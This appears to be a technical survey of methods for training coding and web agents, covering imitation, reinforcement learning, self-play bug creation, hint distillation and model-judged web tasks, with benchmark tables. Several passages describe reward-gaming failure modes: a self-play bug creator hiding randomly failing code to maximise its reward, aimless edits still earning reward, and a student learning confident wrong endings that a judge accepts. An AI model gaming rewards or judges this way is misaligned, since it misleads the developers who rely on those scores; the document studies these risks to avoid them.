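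Some of the second-stage gain may come from the longer context in the evaluation rather than from training. On tasks from May and June 2025, which the training data excluded, the second stage changed the score by −1.5 and +0.5 points, respectively. Overall, scores still rose from 14.5% to 35.0% on the May tasks and from 14.6% to 31.7% on the June tasks, so memorization of older benchmark tasks can't explain the improvement.

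### Reinforcement learning without imitation

Together AI and the Agentica team skipped the imitation stage in their joint project, *DeepSWE* (2025), and started from Qwen3-32B, a newer model. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks, the model's single-attempt score on Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. With 16 attempts per task, the trained model solved 71.0% of tasks at least once, and using verifiers to choose among the 16 runs brought its score to 59%.

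Together AI also tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first been trained to imitate Claude's runs. None improved after 100 iterations. But reinforcement learning did improve SWE-Master's model, which had also been trained on other models' runs. The choice of tasks also mattered. Training on tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym gave limited gains, and on many of those tasks every attempt failed, so the model could not learn from them.

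*SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li et al., 2025) used the same starting model and the same number of tasks from R2E-Gym, and raised the model's score from 24.4% to 39.4% after 125 training steps. During training, the model had an extra code-search tool and got hints when it was stuck or about to run out of steps. With only a basic shell, as many as 50 of 64 training runs failed, too many for efficient learning.

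Cao and colleagues evaluated both the starting and trained models without the search tool, giving them just a shell and a file editor. The 15-point gain therefore comes from a fair comparison, although the trained model learned partly from aided runs, which the next section discusses. The DeepSWE model scored 36.4% in the same simple scaffold, compared with 42.2% in the scaffold it had trained in, so SkyRL-Agent's lower headline score doesn't mean its model is worse.

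The teams disagree on what to do with runs that hit a limit before the agent submits anything. Together AI and Cao's team leave them out of the update. Together AI worries that an agent may stumble on a correct patch early, keep editing files at random and still collect a reward, which would reinforce the aimless editing. Golubev and colleagues warn that many unfinished runs are loops, and that a model never learns to stop looping if training ignores them. Ignoring such runs led to collapse in SWE-Master, which supports the warning. Both concerns could be right, because Together AI's is about unfinished runs that pass the tests and Golubev's is about those that fail.

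### Models that write their own tasks

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as a model improves, because the model learns nothing from tasks it always solves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model both create bugs and fix them. To create a bug, the model removed code or undid past fixes in a working codebase, then weakened the tests so they no longer caught the damage. It then tried to repair the code, given the tests the repair had to pass but no written description of the bug.

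Several automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. The bug's creator earns the most for bugs that the solver rarely fixes. If $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 1.8\,s \quad \text{for } 0 < s < 1,$$

with $-0.8$ if all or none succeed and $-1$ if the bug is invalid. A bug fixed in one of eight attempts earns 0.775, and one fixed in four of eight earns 0.1. Some failed repairs become new bugs, since a half-fixed codebase resembles the mistakes that developers really make.

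Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter Meta model that had been trained by imitation but not by reinforcement learning. After 150 steps of self-play, it gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, where noise was about 2 points, and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than the same model trained with reinforcement learning on human-written issues and tests, even though both benchmarks use written issues, which self-play never included. Training the model only to repair bugs from an earlier self-play run worked less well, so the changing supply of bugs seems to have helped. The finer details of the reward mattered little, as rewarding the bug creator simply for valid bugs worked almost as well.

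The paper's appendix explains why self-play may eventually stop working. A sufficiently capable bug creator could add code that fails at random and obfuscate the whole codebase to hide that code from the solver. The solver's success rate would then stay at the level that maximizes the creator's reward, and the solver would learn nothing. A limited creator could cause a similar failure by making one kind of problem ever harder and neglecting all others. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and keeping self-play short enough that the creator doesn't discover such strategies.

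*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of when the gains stop. The researchers summarized a model's past runs as "skills", short descriptions of recurring failures and useful repairs. The model then created bugs that targeted those weaknesses and trained on them with reinforcement learning, using 12,000 tasks per round. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, already resolved 42.6% of Verified, so it needed much less help with the scaffold than the older models did.

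| Round | Socratic-SWE (%) | Wei's method, rerun (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 45.8 |
| 3 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 52.0 | 48.0 |

The fifth round added only two issues for Socratic-SWE and one for the rerun of Wei's method. Xiao and colleagues attribute the plateau to the fixed set of codebases, which offers fewer new weaknesses to target each round.

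Other forms of self-play did worse. R-Zero rewards the answer that most attempts agree on, without running tests, and after three rounds it performed worse than the starting model. Two more methods peaked in the second round. Even a method whose tasks came from a 397-billion-parameter teacher declined slightly in the third round.

*Socratic-SWE* isn't quite a closed loop, because a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the skills. When the 9-billion-parameter model wrote its own, it still reached 49.8% after three rounds, 0.6 points lower than with the larger model's skills. How much a stronger model can add depends on its role, though. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), self-play by the student alone scored 2.6 points lower on SWE-bench Pro than a version with teacher demonstrations.

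### Rounds and runs

| Project | Starting model | Gain from imitation | Gain from reinforcement learning | Rounds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pan and colleagues, Lite | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | +3.0 | none tried | Stalled after 2 |
| Pan and colleagues, Lite | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | +0.7 | none tried | Stalled after 1 |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | +9.1 | +18.5 | 1 of imitation, then over 100 short ones |
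| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | none tried alone | +19 | 200 short ones |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | none tried | +15.0 | 125 short ones |
| Wei and colleagues | CWM-sft 32B | none tried | +10.4 | 150 short ones |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | none tried | +9.4 | Nearly flat by the 5th |

The gains are in percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, except in the rows marked Lite. A "short" round is one update of the model after a batch of runs, so it uses far fewer runs than a round of imitation.

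Part of the difference between reinforcement learning and repeated imitation may come from the amount of practice, since none of these teams gave repeated imitation as many runs as reinforcement learning received. DeepSWE used about 102,000 runs over 200 steps, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task, while Pan's two rounds in MoatlessTools used 13,800 per model. Golubev's single round of imitation used 72,490 runs and gained much more than Pan's did, though it also started from a model with more formatting errors to remove.

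### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Pass@k is a partial test. If training only improves consistency, the trained model should do clearly better with one attempt, and the starting model should catch up as both get more attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, the starting models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training. Imitating a different teacher, however, could add new ways of reasoning.

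*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, reports a similar crossover. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

SWE-Master shows the same narrowing among coding agents. Reinforcement learning put its student 3.6 points ahead with one attempt, but only 0.6 points ahead when a verifier chose the best of eight. But the verifier also limits what either version can score with eight attempts, so Song and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than a pass@8 comparison would be.

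In Golubev's results, reinforcement learning raised pass@10 by 15.4 points, nearly as much as pass@1. This doesn't establish that the model learned to solve new tasks, because ten attempts can miss tasks it could already solve. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 2% to 10%, its chance of solving the task in ten attempts rises from 18% to 65%, even though it could solve the task before.

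In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that agents gain new abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. The most interesting questions require two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. On 100 of these questions, the starting model did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but with 64 attempts the trained model solved 81 and the starting model solved 77.

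The trained model solved only five questions that the starting model missed, and it missed one that the starting model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. Also, 64 failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a question, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 more than half the time.

The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert runs on the same 200 training questions solved only 73 test questions, given 64 attempts at each. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after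 reinforcement learning. The expert runs came from the dataset's annotations, so this comparison doesn't show how well imitating the model's own successes would have worked.

Both sides largely agree on the mechanism. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning shifts the model towards strategies it already had, mostly in how it reasons about what it finds. They count this as a new ability because the model now solves questions it had previously failed on every attempt.

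Coding agents raise the same problem of definition. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the starting model failed 83 of 113 tasks, but most failures were close. In 84% of the failures, the agent's change broke no existing test, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests that the change was supposed to fix. After training, the model more often implemented the whole specification and kept track of what had to keep working. The starting model had already done most of the work on many of these tasks, but only the trained model produced a change that a developer could use.

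Greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability for further rounds of training. If a model succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time, ten attempts have only a 1% chance of producing a successful run. If training on related tasks raises the success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 65%, and the next round can learn from a task that the earlier model almost never solved.

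## Training on runs made with hints or known answers

Training a model only on its own successful runs leaves out the tasks it always fails. Developers can collect successful runs on these tasks by helping the model, for example with a hint based on the known fix. They then train the model on those runs so that it can solve such tasks without help. Two coding agents trained this way gained about 7 and 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 1 to 3 points from plain self-training.

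If the student beats the unaided teacher, another round of training is worthwhile because developers can give the improved model the same kind of help. Only one of the experiments below compared the student with the aided teacher, which is much harder to beat. The student did better, but on short programming problems rather than whole codebases.

### What the help changes

Filtering can only rescale the probabilities of runs that the teacher already produces. A hint $h$ changes the probabilities themselves, so the kept runs now follow

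$$q_h(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\tau \mid x, h)\,\mathbf{1}[\tau \text{ succeeds}]}{p_h(x)},$$

where $p_h(x)$ is the teacher's success rate with the hint. The student learns to produce the same run from the task $x$ alone. With a useful hint, fewer hard tasks end up without a single usable run.

Training on aided runs is risky because they may contain steps that make sense only with the help. Suppose a bug is in one of four files and nothing in the issue indicates which. A teacher given the answer opens the right file immediately. A student trained to imitate this run without the hint learns to pick a file and start editing, which works a quarter of the time. Searching first would have found the bug every time. Filtering for successful runs doesn't remove this one, because it passes all the tests.

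### A short hint after each failure

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, started with Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air. They first fine-tuned both on successful runs by a third model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, to teach them to use OpenHands. Each round of the main method then has four steps:

1. The model attempts the SWE-Gym tasks, and the outcomes sort its runs into successes and failures.
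2. A program shortens each failed run to its actions and a few snippets of output. DeepSeek-V3 compares this record with the human developers' fix and writes a hint. The paper describes the hints as typically a single sentence or phrase, though the prompt asks for two or three sentences.
3. The model starts the task again with the hint added to the issue text.
4. The model trains on the successes from both the first attempts and the hinted ones.

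The team ran three rounds and tested the models without hints. The paper doesn't spell out whether the hints stayed in the training text.

| Source of the training runs | Qwen pass@1 (%) | Qwen pass@5 (%) | GLM pass@1 (%) | GLM pass@5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 43.0 | – | 35.2 | – |
| Own successes only | 44.0 | 67.2 | 38.0 | 58.8 |
| Reflection on the failed run | 43.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 59.8 |
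| Plan from DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 | 70.2 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 picks each action | 45.8 | 68.8 | 39.4 | 59.0 |
| Hint partway through the run | 47.2 | 67.8 | 41.0 | 59.6 |
| Hint at the start | 51.2 | 70.2 | 42.0 | 60.8 |

All scores are on SWE-bench Verified. With hints at the start, the Qwen model improved throughout training and clearly surpassed its unaided teacher, resolving 41 more issues than the unaided starting model in the same scaffold. Training only on its own successes added just one point, much as self-training stalled in SWE-Gym.

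The GLM result is less impressive. The model trained on hinted runs still beat the starting model by 6.8 points, but the reflection method came within two points, or ten issues, of the hinted model's score, and that gap could be noise. The team chose the best of three checkpoints for every method, which probably raises all the trained models' scores a little.

With five attempts, the lead over plain self-training shrinks to 3 points for Qwen and 2 for GLM. Wang and colleagues conclude that the hints mainly help the model solve, on its first attempt, problems it previously solved only occasionally. They didn't report how often the hinted model solves Verified tasks, so we don't know whether the trained models surpass it.

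Wang and colleagues also argue that the hints taught general strategies, because the models improved in programming languages they weren't trained on. The evidence for this is thin. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen solved 21.0% of the issues after training with hints and 18.3% after plain self-training, while GLM solved 18.3% and 16.7%. These differences amount to about eight and five issues out of 300. Qwen also reached 21.0% with the reflection method.

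The Qwen figures on that benchmark are also slightly inconsistent. Plain self-training scores 18.3% with one attempt, 42.3% with three and 47.7% with five. If all three figures came from the same five attempts per task, the five-attempt score would have to be at least about 49%. The single-attempt scores may come from a separate run or from different settings.

Kimi-K2 supplied the first training runs, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the hints. DeepSeek-V3 probably didn't pass on better coding skills, because it scores below the Qwen and GLM models on Verified, according to the paper. The new information came mostly from the human fixes.

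One of the paper's examples shows how specific that information can be. A user of pandas, a Python data library, asks for a new argument called `suffixes`. The hint specifies the name `result_names` instead, along with a particular default value. No model could work out that name from the issue, however skilled. The hint fills a gap in the task description, and if the team removed the hint before training, the run would show a model ignoring the name the user asked for. It's unclear how many of the hinted successes are like this.

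### Easier successes can be worse lessons

More help produces more successful runs, but not necessarily a better student. In one comparison method, a simple form of tree search, the model proposes several actions at each step and DeepSeek-V3, which has the known fix, picks one. On tasks the model had previously failed, this method succeeded slightly more often than short hints did, yet the Qwen student trained on its runs scored 5.4 points lower than the one trained on the hinted runs.

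Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a run departs from the model's normal behaviour. They argue that picking every action pushes a run away from what the model would have done, while in a hinted run the model chooses every action itself. That can't be the full explanation, because a hinted run is natural for the model only when it has the hint. Another possible explanation is that a short hint changes the plan but leaves the model to gather the evidence, whereas a judge that knows the answer can steer the model to the right file for no visible reason.

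The timing of the hint also matters, at least for Qwen. Inserting the same hints partway through a run gave 47.2% instead of 51.2%. By then, the model may have spent many steps on a wrong idea, and the student learns to imitate those steps too.

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already found that heavily guided runs can harm a student. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the known patch and wrote a plan, an explanation of the error, and the file and location to change. Qwen2.5-72B then used this guidance to retry the tasks it had failed, in a simplified scaffold that locates the fault and then repairs it. The guidance raised the average number of training tasks solved from 138 to only 165 out of 817.

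After plain fine-tuning, the student scored 16.8% on SWE-bench Verified when the training data included guided runs, compared with 20.8% when it didn't. Da and colleagues suspect that the student overfitted to the guidance prompt, even though their instructions told the model to explain its thinking as if it had no hint.

The guided runs did seem to help with direct preference optimisation, another training method, which pairs a successful run with a failed one on the same task and makes the success more likely relative to the failure. The untrained model scored 9.4%. Training raised this to 22.4% with guided runs in the pairs and 19.8% without them, so most of the gain didn't depend on guidance. The 2.6-point difference amounts to 13 issues and is smaller than the paper's margin of 3.6 points on the final score. With 32 attempts, the guided version led by 38.4% to 34.2%, which is somewhat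 better evidence that guidance helped.

Claude also supplied some of the training runs, so this isn't a clean case of a model surpassing itself. The student also scores far below Claude. Da and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older version, at 50.8% with a fuller version of the scaffold.

In *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, Wang and colleagues compared their hints with two kinds of guidance adapted from Agent-RLVR, including the plans in the table above, but replaced preference optimisation with plain fine-tuning. Da and colleagues had found this combination harmful, so the comparison probably understates what Agent-RLVR can do.

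### Runs built around the known patch

If the problem with aided runs is that they contain steps nothing in the run justifies, developers could use the patch to guide the teacher and reject those steps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) does this in two phases.

In the first phase, two language-model agents work backwards from the human patch. One lists the facts and intermediate steps a developer would need before the fix made sense, each with an action that would reveal it. The other deletes any item that someone could think of only by knowing the patch. The final list for a typical task has 18 items.

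In the second phase, the teacher works on the task without seeing the patch or the list. The system samples two ten-step continuations, and a separate agent may rewrite one step in each to steer the teacher towards the next item on the list. A rewritten step can mention only files and functions that have already appeared in the run, and a language-model judge must find that the earlier output supports the step's reasoning. The system keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, commits roughly the first half and repeats the process. The final patch must still pass the tests.

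The training runs therefore come from a search by several agents, but each one reads like the work of a single agent. In one example from Moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, a function ignores the filters a user passes to it. Without help, the teacher searched the wrong layer of the code, rewrote much of it and broke an existing test. In the curated run, the system replaced one empty step with one that checked how a neighbouring function reads its filters. The teacher then found the right helper function by itself and fixed the bug in one line.

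Students trained on these runs did much better than students trained on the same teacher's ordinary successful runs. The scores below are from SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, and both students started from Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Student | Teacher | Ordinary successes (%) | Same number of curated runs (%) | All curated runs (%) | Total gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6 | 42.4 | 50.4 | +10.8 |
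| 32B | GLM-5 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 49.0 | +10.6 |
| 14B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0 | 37.6 | 43.2 | +7.2 |
| 14B | GLM-5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 42.8 | +8.0 |

With equal numbers of runs, curated runs are only 0.8 to 2.8 points better. Most of the gain comes from having more runs, and the extra runs are largely from tasks the teacher couldn't solve alone. Both teachers failed at least 64% of the training tasks under ordinary sampling.

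Extra attempts were a poor substitute for the patch. With four attempts per task, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 34.3% of the training tasks at least once, up from about 29% with one attempt. Collecting these successful runs took about 20% more computing time than collecting the curated runs, and the 32-billion-parameter student trained on them reached 43.2%.

The project also provides the best evidence that training on unjustified steps harms the student. When the team dropped the checks on rewritten steps, the larger student's score fell from 50.4% to 43.2% and the smaller one's fell by 8.2 points, even though every run in the training set still ended in a patch that passed the tests.

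None of these students is likely to have surpassed its teacher. The paper gives no teacher scores on Verified, but Ludwig and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-480B at 69.6% in OpenHands, 19 points above the best student here. Their 32-billion-parameter student of that teacher reached 62.2% without using known patches, after training on more than 300,000 runs. So far, known patches have helped students learn more from a small set of tasks, but they haven't raised a student above the level that ordinary imitation can reach with enough data.

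An aided teacher would be even harder to beat. When the teachers received everything on the list except the code change, they solved 94% and 97% of the training tasks, compared with 29% and 35% when they received only the issue. Adding the facts without the plans roughly doubled those issue-only rates.

### An unaided student that beats its aided teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use help in another way. The student answers a question, and the same model then rereads that answer with feedback in its prompt, such as an error message. This aided copy is the teacher. It doesn't write a new answer, but gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training minimises

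$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer up to token $t$, and $f$ is the feedback. The update changes only the first term, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse.

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is that $n$ should be excluded. The teacher's predictions then differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have penalised every token in the answer equally. The student also learns from its own answers, so it isn't imitating a run that jumps straight to the solution.

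The team tested this on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B, which scores 27.9% without training or help. For each kind of feedback, they measured the aided teacher's score before training and the student's score without help afterwards.

| Feedback to the teacher | Aided teacher before training (%) | Unaided student after training (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
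| A correct answer from another attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the student's first attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

The student beat the original aided teacher by 5 to 7 points in three of the four cases and tied in the other. The standard deviations over three training runs are at most 1.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be noise. The correct answers came from the model's own attempts, not from human solutions.

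In the standard version of the method, the teacher and student are the same model, so the teacher improves along with the student. But the student still reached a best score of 48.8% when the team froze the teacher's weights at the start. The student may have surpassed the teacher because it learned from corrections to many attempts with different mistakes, while the teacher had only one chance to correct an answer using a single piece of feedback.

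Imitating the aided answers worked less well. Hübotter and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the aided teacher's successful answers, which is closer to what Wang's team did. The fine-tuned model scored 42.7%, almost 15 points above the unaided model but only level with the aided teacher.

A large reservation is that the students appear to have practised on the same 131 questions that produced their final scores, with only some of the tests held back for grading. They may partly have learned the answers. A contest problem takes one answer and no tools, so the result doesn't show that a coding agent could do the same over a hundred steps. The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

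*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a student towards an aided teacher doesn't always improve the student, even when the teacher is better, and that training can settle on a worse policy than the best available. The paper proposes a different measure of the distance between student and teacher. With this measure, and under some assumptions, each small step towards a better teacher improves the student.

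### Tasks with no known answer

In both *Hindsight Hint Distillation* and *From Patches to Trajectories*, the extra information came from human developers who had already fixed the bugs. The gains show that a model can learn from a known answer without seeing the reasoning behind it, but not that it can keep improving once there are no more known answers to learn from. That limit may not become a problem for ordinary software for a long time, since public code contains a huge number of past fixes, but it matters more for work that nobody has done before.

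Test results are the best-supported replacement for known answers. Hübotter and colleagues also ran their method on individual contest problems so hard that the original model solved them less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts. The model had no correct answer to learn from and trained only on feedback from its failures. It found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. Someone still has to write the tests, but that can be much easier than solving the problem.

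Agents also get feedback from every action they take. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) shows the teacher what happened after an action, asks it to reassess the choice, and trains the student to choose without seeing the outcome. This needs no reference answer, though the result of one action is often weak evidence of whether the whole plan is sound.

A model can also write its own hints after a failure. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), about a third of these hints were wrong or empty. The paper recommends the method for mistakes that are easy to recognise afterwards, such as badly formed tool calls and repeated requests, and makes no claim about failures the model can't diagnose. For the smaller of its two models, the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was small. Self-written hints may therefore fix the loops and formatting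 errors that limit weak agents, but they are less likely to explain a bug the model doesn't understand.

For issues without a known patch, *From Patches to Trajectories* suggests letting the teacher write one and accepting it if several attempts agree or if it passes automatically generated checks, but doesn't test this. Relying on agreement is risky because a model can make the same mistake every time, which may be why R-Zero's majority-vote rewards made its model worse.

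## Web and tool-use agents

Most tasks on the live web have no known answer or test, so developers usually use a language model to judge whether a run succeeded. This leaves more room for error in the training runs and final scores than the unit tests used for coding agents. In four projects, a student web agent outscored a model that had supplied its training runs. Two of those students scored lower than the same model on tasks from other sources, and the other two results depend on a language model's judgment.

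Developers were training agents on recorded runs before most of the work on coding agents began. FireAct and AgentTuning, both from 2023, trained weaker models on runs by GPT-4. FireAct's tasks involved answering questions with a search tool, and AgentTuning's included using databases and websites. In 2024, AgentGym added a stage in which the student explores by itself and learns from its successes.

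AgentTuning's students scored lower than GPT-4 on MiniWoB++, a set of small exercises on single web pages, such as filling in a form. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores of 36.5% for the largest student (70 billion parameters), 53.0% for GPT-4 and 39.6% for GPT-3.5. Llama 3 70B, a newer open model without this training, scored 48.7%.

### Short runs, invented tasks and model judges

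Web runs are shorter than coding runs, which often take 20 to 60 steps. Successful web runs average 7.7 steps in Pahuja and colleagues' data and 7.0 in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026). Shorter runs should help students, because errors have fewer steps in which to compound. At a 1% error rate per step, 93% of seven-step runs contain no error, compared with 74% of 30-step runs.

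Developers also need far more web tasks than people have written, so they use language models to generate them. In some projects, a model browses a site and proposes tasks, which an agent then attempts. In others, the agent explores first and a model writes a task to fit what it did. The second approach rarely produces an impossible task, but the teacher never has to work out how to complete a task set in advance.

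In *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) asked people to carry out tasks that models and human annotators had invented for 100 websites. The participants could complete 89% of the best model's tasks and 54% of the annotators' tasks. The annotators did worst on obscure sites, which they didn't know.

Feasible tasks can still be too easy. Gemini 3 Pro, the teacher in Lù and Reddy's project, completed 69 to 85% of the tasks it invented, depending on the site. On the same sites, it completed only 51.2% of the human-written tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted web applications such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. Programs check WebArena results, while Gemini 3 Pro judged its own results on the invented tasks, so lenient judging may explain part of the difference.

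Trabucco and colleagues found that their judge classified 82.6% of runs correctly, and up to 93.1% when it was most confident. The lower accuracy is a problem for training data on hard tasks. If an agent completes one task in six and the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, just under half of the runs it accepts would be real successes at 82.6% accuracy, compared with about 73% at 93.1%. Developers can get cleaner data by keeping only the most confident verdicts, but they lose some good runs.

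In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) took a different precaution and kept only training examples that two judges from different model families both approved. This helps if the judges make different mistakes.

A judge's errors also affect test scores. If a judge accepts 83% of successes and 17% of failures from every model, a real 10-point gap shrinks to 6.6 points, but the worse model can come out ahead only by chance. A judge whose error rates differ between models can consistently put the worse one ahead. For example, if a student and teacher each complete half the tasks, but the student has learned to end its failed runs in a way that the judge accepts 25% of the time instead of 17%, the student would score 54% and the teacher 50%.

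A student could easily learn to give confident but wrong answers without anyone intending it, because it trains on runs that a judge accepted. The judge accepts failed runs more often when they end with a confident wrong answer than when they end with an error message, so the student sees more of those answers.

The scores also depend on the information given to the judge. Logeswaran and colleagues first scored three agents from the final screenshot alone, then added the page's URL, and then the agent's past actions.

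| Agent | Screenshot (%) | With address (%) | With past actions too (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Computer Use | 12.6 | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| Teacher, Llama 3.1 405B | 19.0 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| Student, Mistral Small 24B | 25.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 |

The address helps because it often contains the dates and places the agent selected. Showing the judge past actions inflates its scores. If an agent tried to type "New York" into a field, the judge tends to count the text as entered, and its verdicts agree less with human ones. Including past actions raised Claude's score by five points and the other two agents' scores by almost nothing, so the choice of inputs can change a comparison between different kinds of agent. The student's lead over its teacher stayed between 6.0 and 7.4 points.

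### A student graded by its teacher

The most surprising of the four wins is in the revised version of Trabucco's paper, *InSTA*, where a student with 1.7 billion parameters completed 56.9% of the test tasks. That was more than Qwen3-235B, which collected the student's training runs and is about 140 times as large.

The education company DeepLearning.AI describes the procedure in *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*. Language models picked 150,000 suitable websites and wrote simple tasks for them, such as comparing the prices of two cameras. A task had to fit in 20 words and couldn't require logging in or changing the site. Qwen3-235B attempted the tasks, and a separate copy judged the runs. Trabucco and colleagues then trained the student on the 10,500 tasks that the judge rated as certainly finished. Before training, the student completed 11.5% of the test tasks.

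The test used 3,000 more tasks of the same kind, on 3,000 sites. With so many tasks, chance should account for only about a point of difference between two models. The judge is a bigger concern, because the same model produced the training runs, chose which ones to keep and graded the main result. The judge might favor its own runs, which would hurt the student. But the student trained only on endings that the judge had accepted with full confidence, which would help the student.

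Three other models also judged the runs. According to three of the four judges, the student completed more tasks than two of the three larger models it was compared with (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick). On WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks that other researchers wrote for 15 sites, only two of the four judges put it ahead of two larger models. The student's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a single judge, but the evidence for it is weaker on tasks written by other researchers.

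If the lead is real, it is probably because the untrained teacher often failed for reasons that training easily fixes, such as malformed actions or not knowing when to stop, rather than because the much smaller student knows more about the web. Such failures would be a large share of the total on simple tasks. A better prompt might also fix many of them, and would be an easier way to improve the teacher.

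### The student's own kind of task

Pahuja and colleagues used GPT-4o for their whole pipeline. The model proposed a vague task from a site's homepage and took a first action. After each further action, it rewrote the task to match what had happened, so "find today's deals" might become a task to proceed to checkout with a particular router. It then summarised the whole run as a task description and judged whether the run had fulfilled it. Of 175,000 runs, 94,000 passed.

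The teacher had unusual help in these runs because it could change the goal as it went along. When the team generated 100 new tasks in the same way and gave the teacher, GPT-4o, the finished descriptions from the start, it completed only 16%. Training on about 30,000 of the successful runs raised a student based on Qwen2-VL-7B from 6% to 18%, but its lead over the teacher is only two tasks out of 100.

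The result reversed on Mind2Web-Live, where people marked the key points that a correct run must reach on live websites. GPT-4o completed 25.3% of tasks and the student 19.3%. Only 83 of the tasks still worked, so the gap is five tasks and could also be chance. However, GPT-4o reached 58.5% of a task's key points on average, and the student 45.3%. This gap is wider, and the measure uses more of each run, so GPT-4o is probably the better agent outside its own pipeline.

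The paper also reports that the student outperforms GPT-4 on MiniWoB++, 53.3% to 53.0%, which is effectively a tie. GPT-4 is also an older model than GPT-4o, which produced the runs.

### Familiar websites

In *Go-Browse*, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) tested whether a student can gain from knowing a few websites well, an approach similar to that of SERA's specialists, which trained on one codebase. They explored 100 pages on five of WebArena's sites. At each page, agents proposed tasks and noted links to new pages to explore later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried each task up to three times, and GPT-4o judged the attempts. If Claude succeeded at least once, the cheaper GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B also tried the task.

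Half of the cheaper models' attempts started on the page where the agents had found the task, and half started at the site's entrance. Starting on the right page was another form of help, and it raised success rates most for tasks on pages deep within a site and for the weaker Qwen model, which often couldn't find such pages by itself.

The student, also Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 8.3% to 21.7% on WebArena after training on the 9,504 successful runs. GPT-4o mini scored 19.3%. This is the fairest test of the four because people wrote the test tasks, programs checked the results and every model used the same scaffold. The student's lead is about 20 of 812 tasks. Gandhi and Neubig's bootstrap test, which resamples the tasks to estimate the effect of chance, gives $p = 0.108$, so the evidence is only moderate.

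GPT-4o mini was also not the student's main source of skill. It supplied 36.6% of the successful runs used to train the student, while Claude supplied 33.9% and the student's own starting model 29.5%. Claude scores 45.4% on WebArena, more than twice the student's score. Picking one of the three models at random for each task, weighted by its share of the runs, would give a score of about 25%. The student scored lower, so there is no sign that it combined their strengths.

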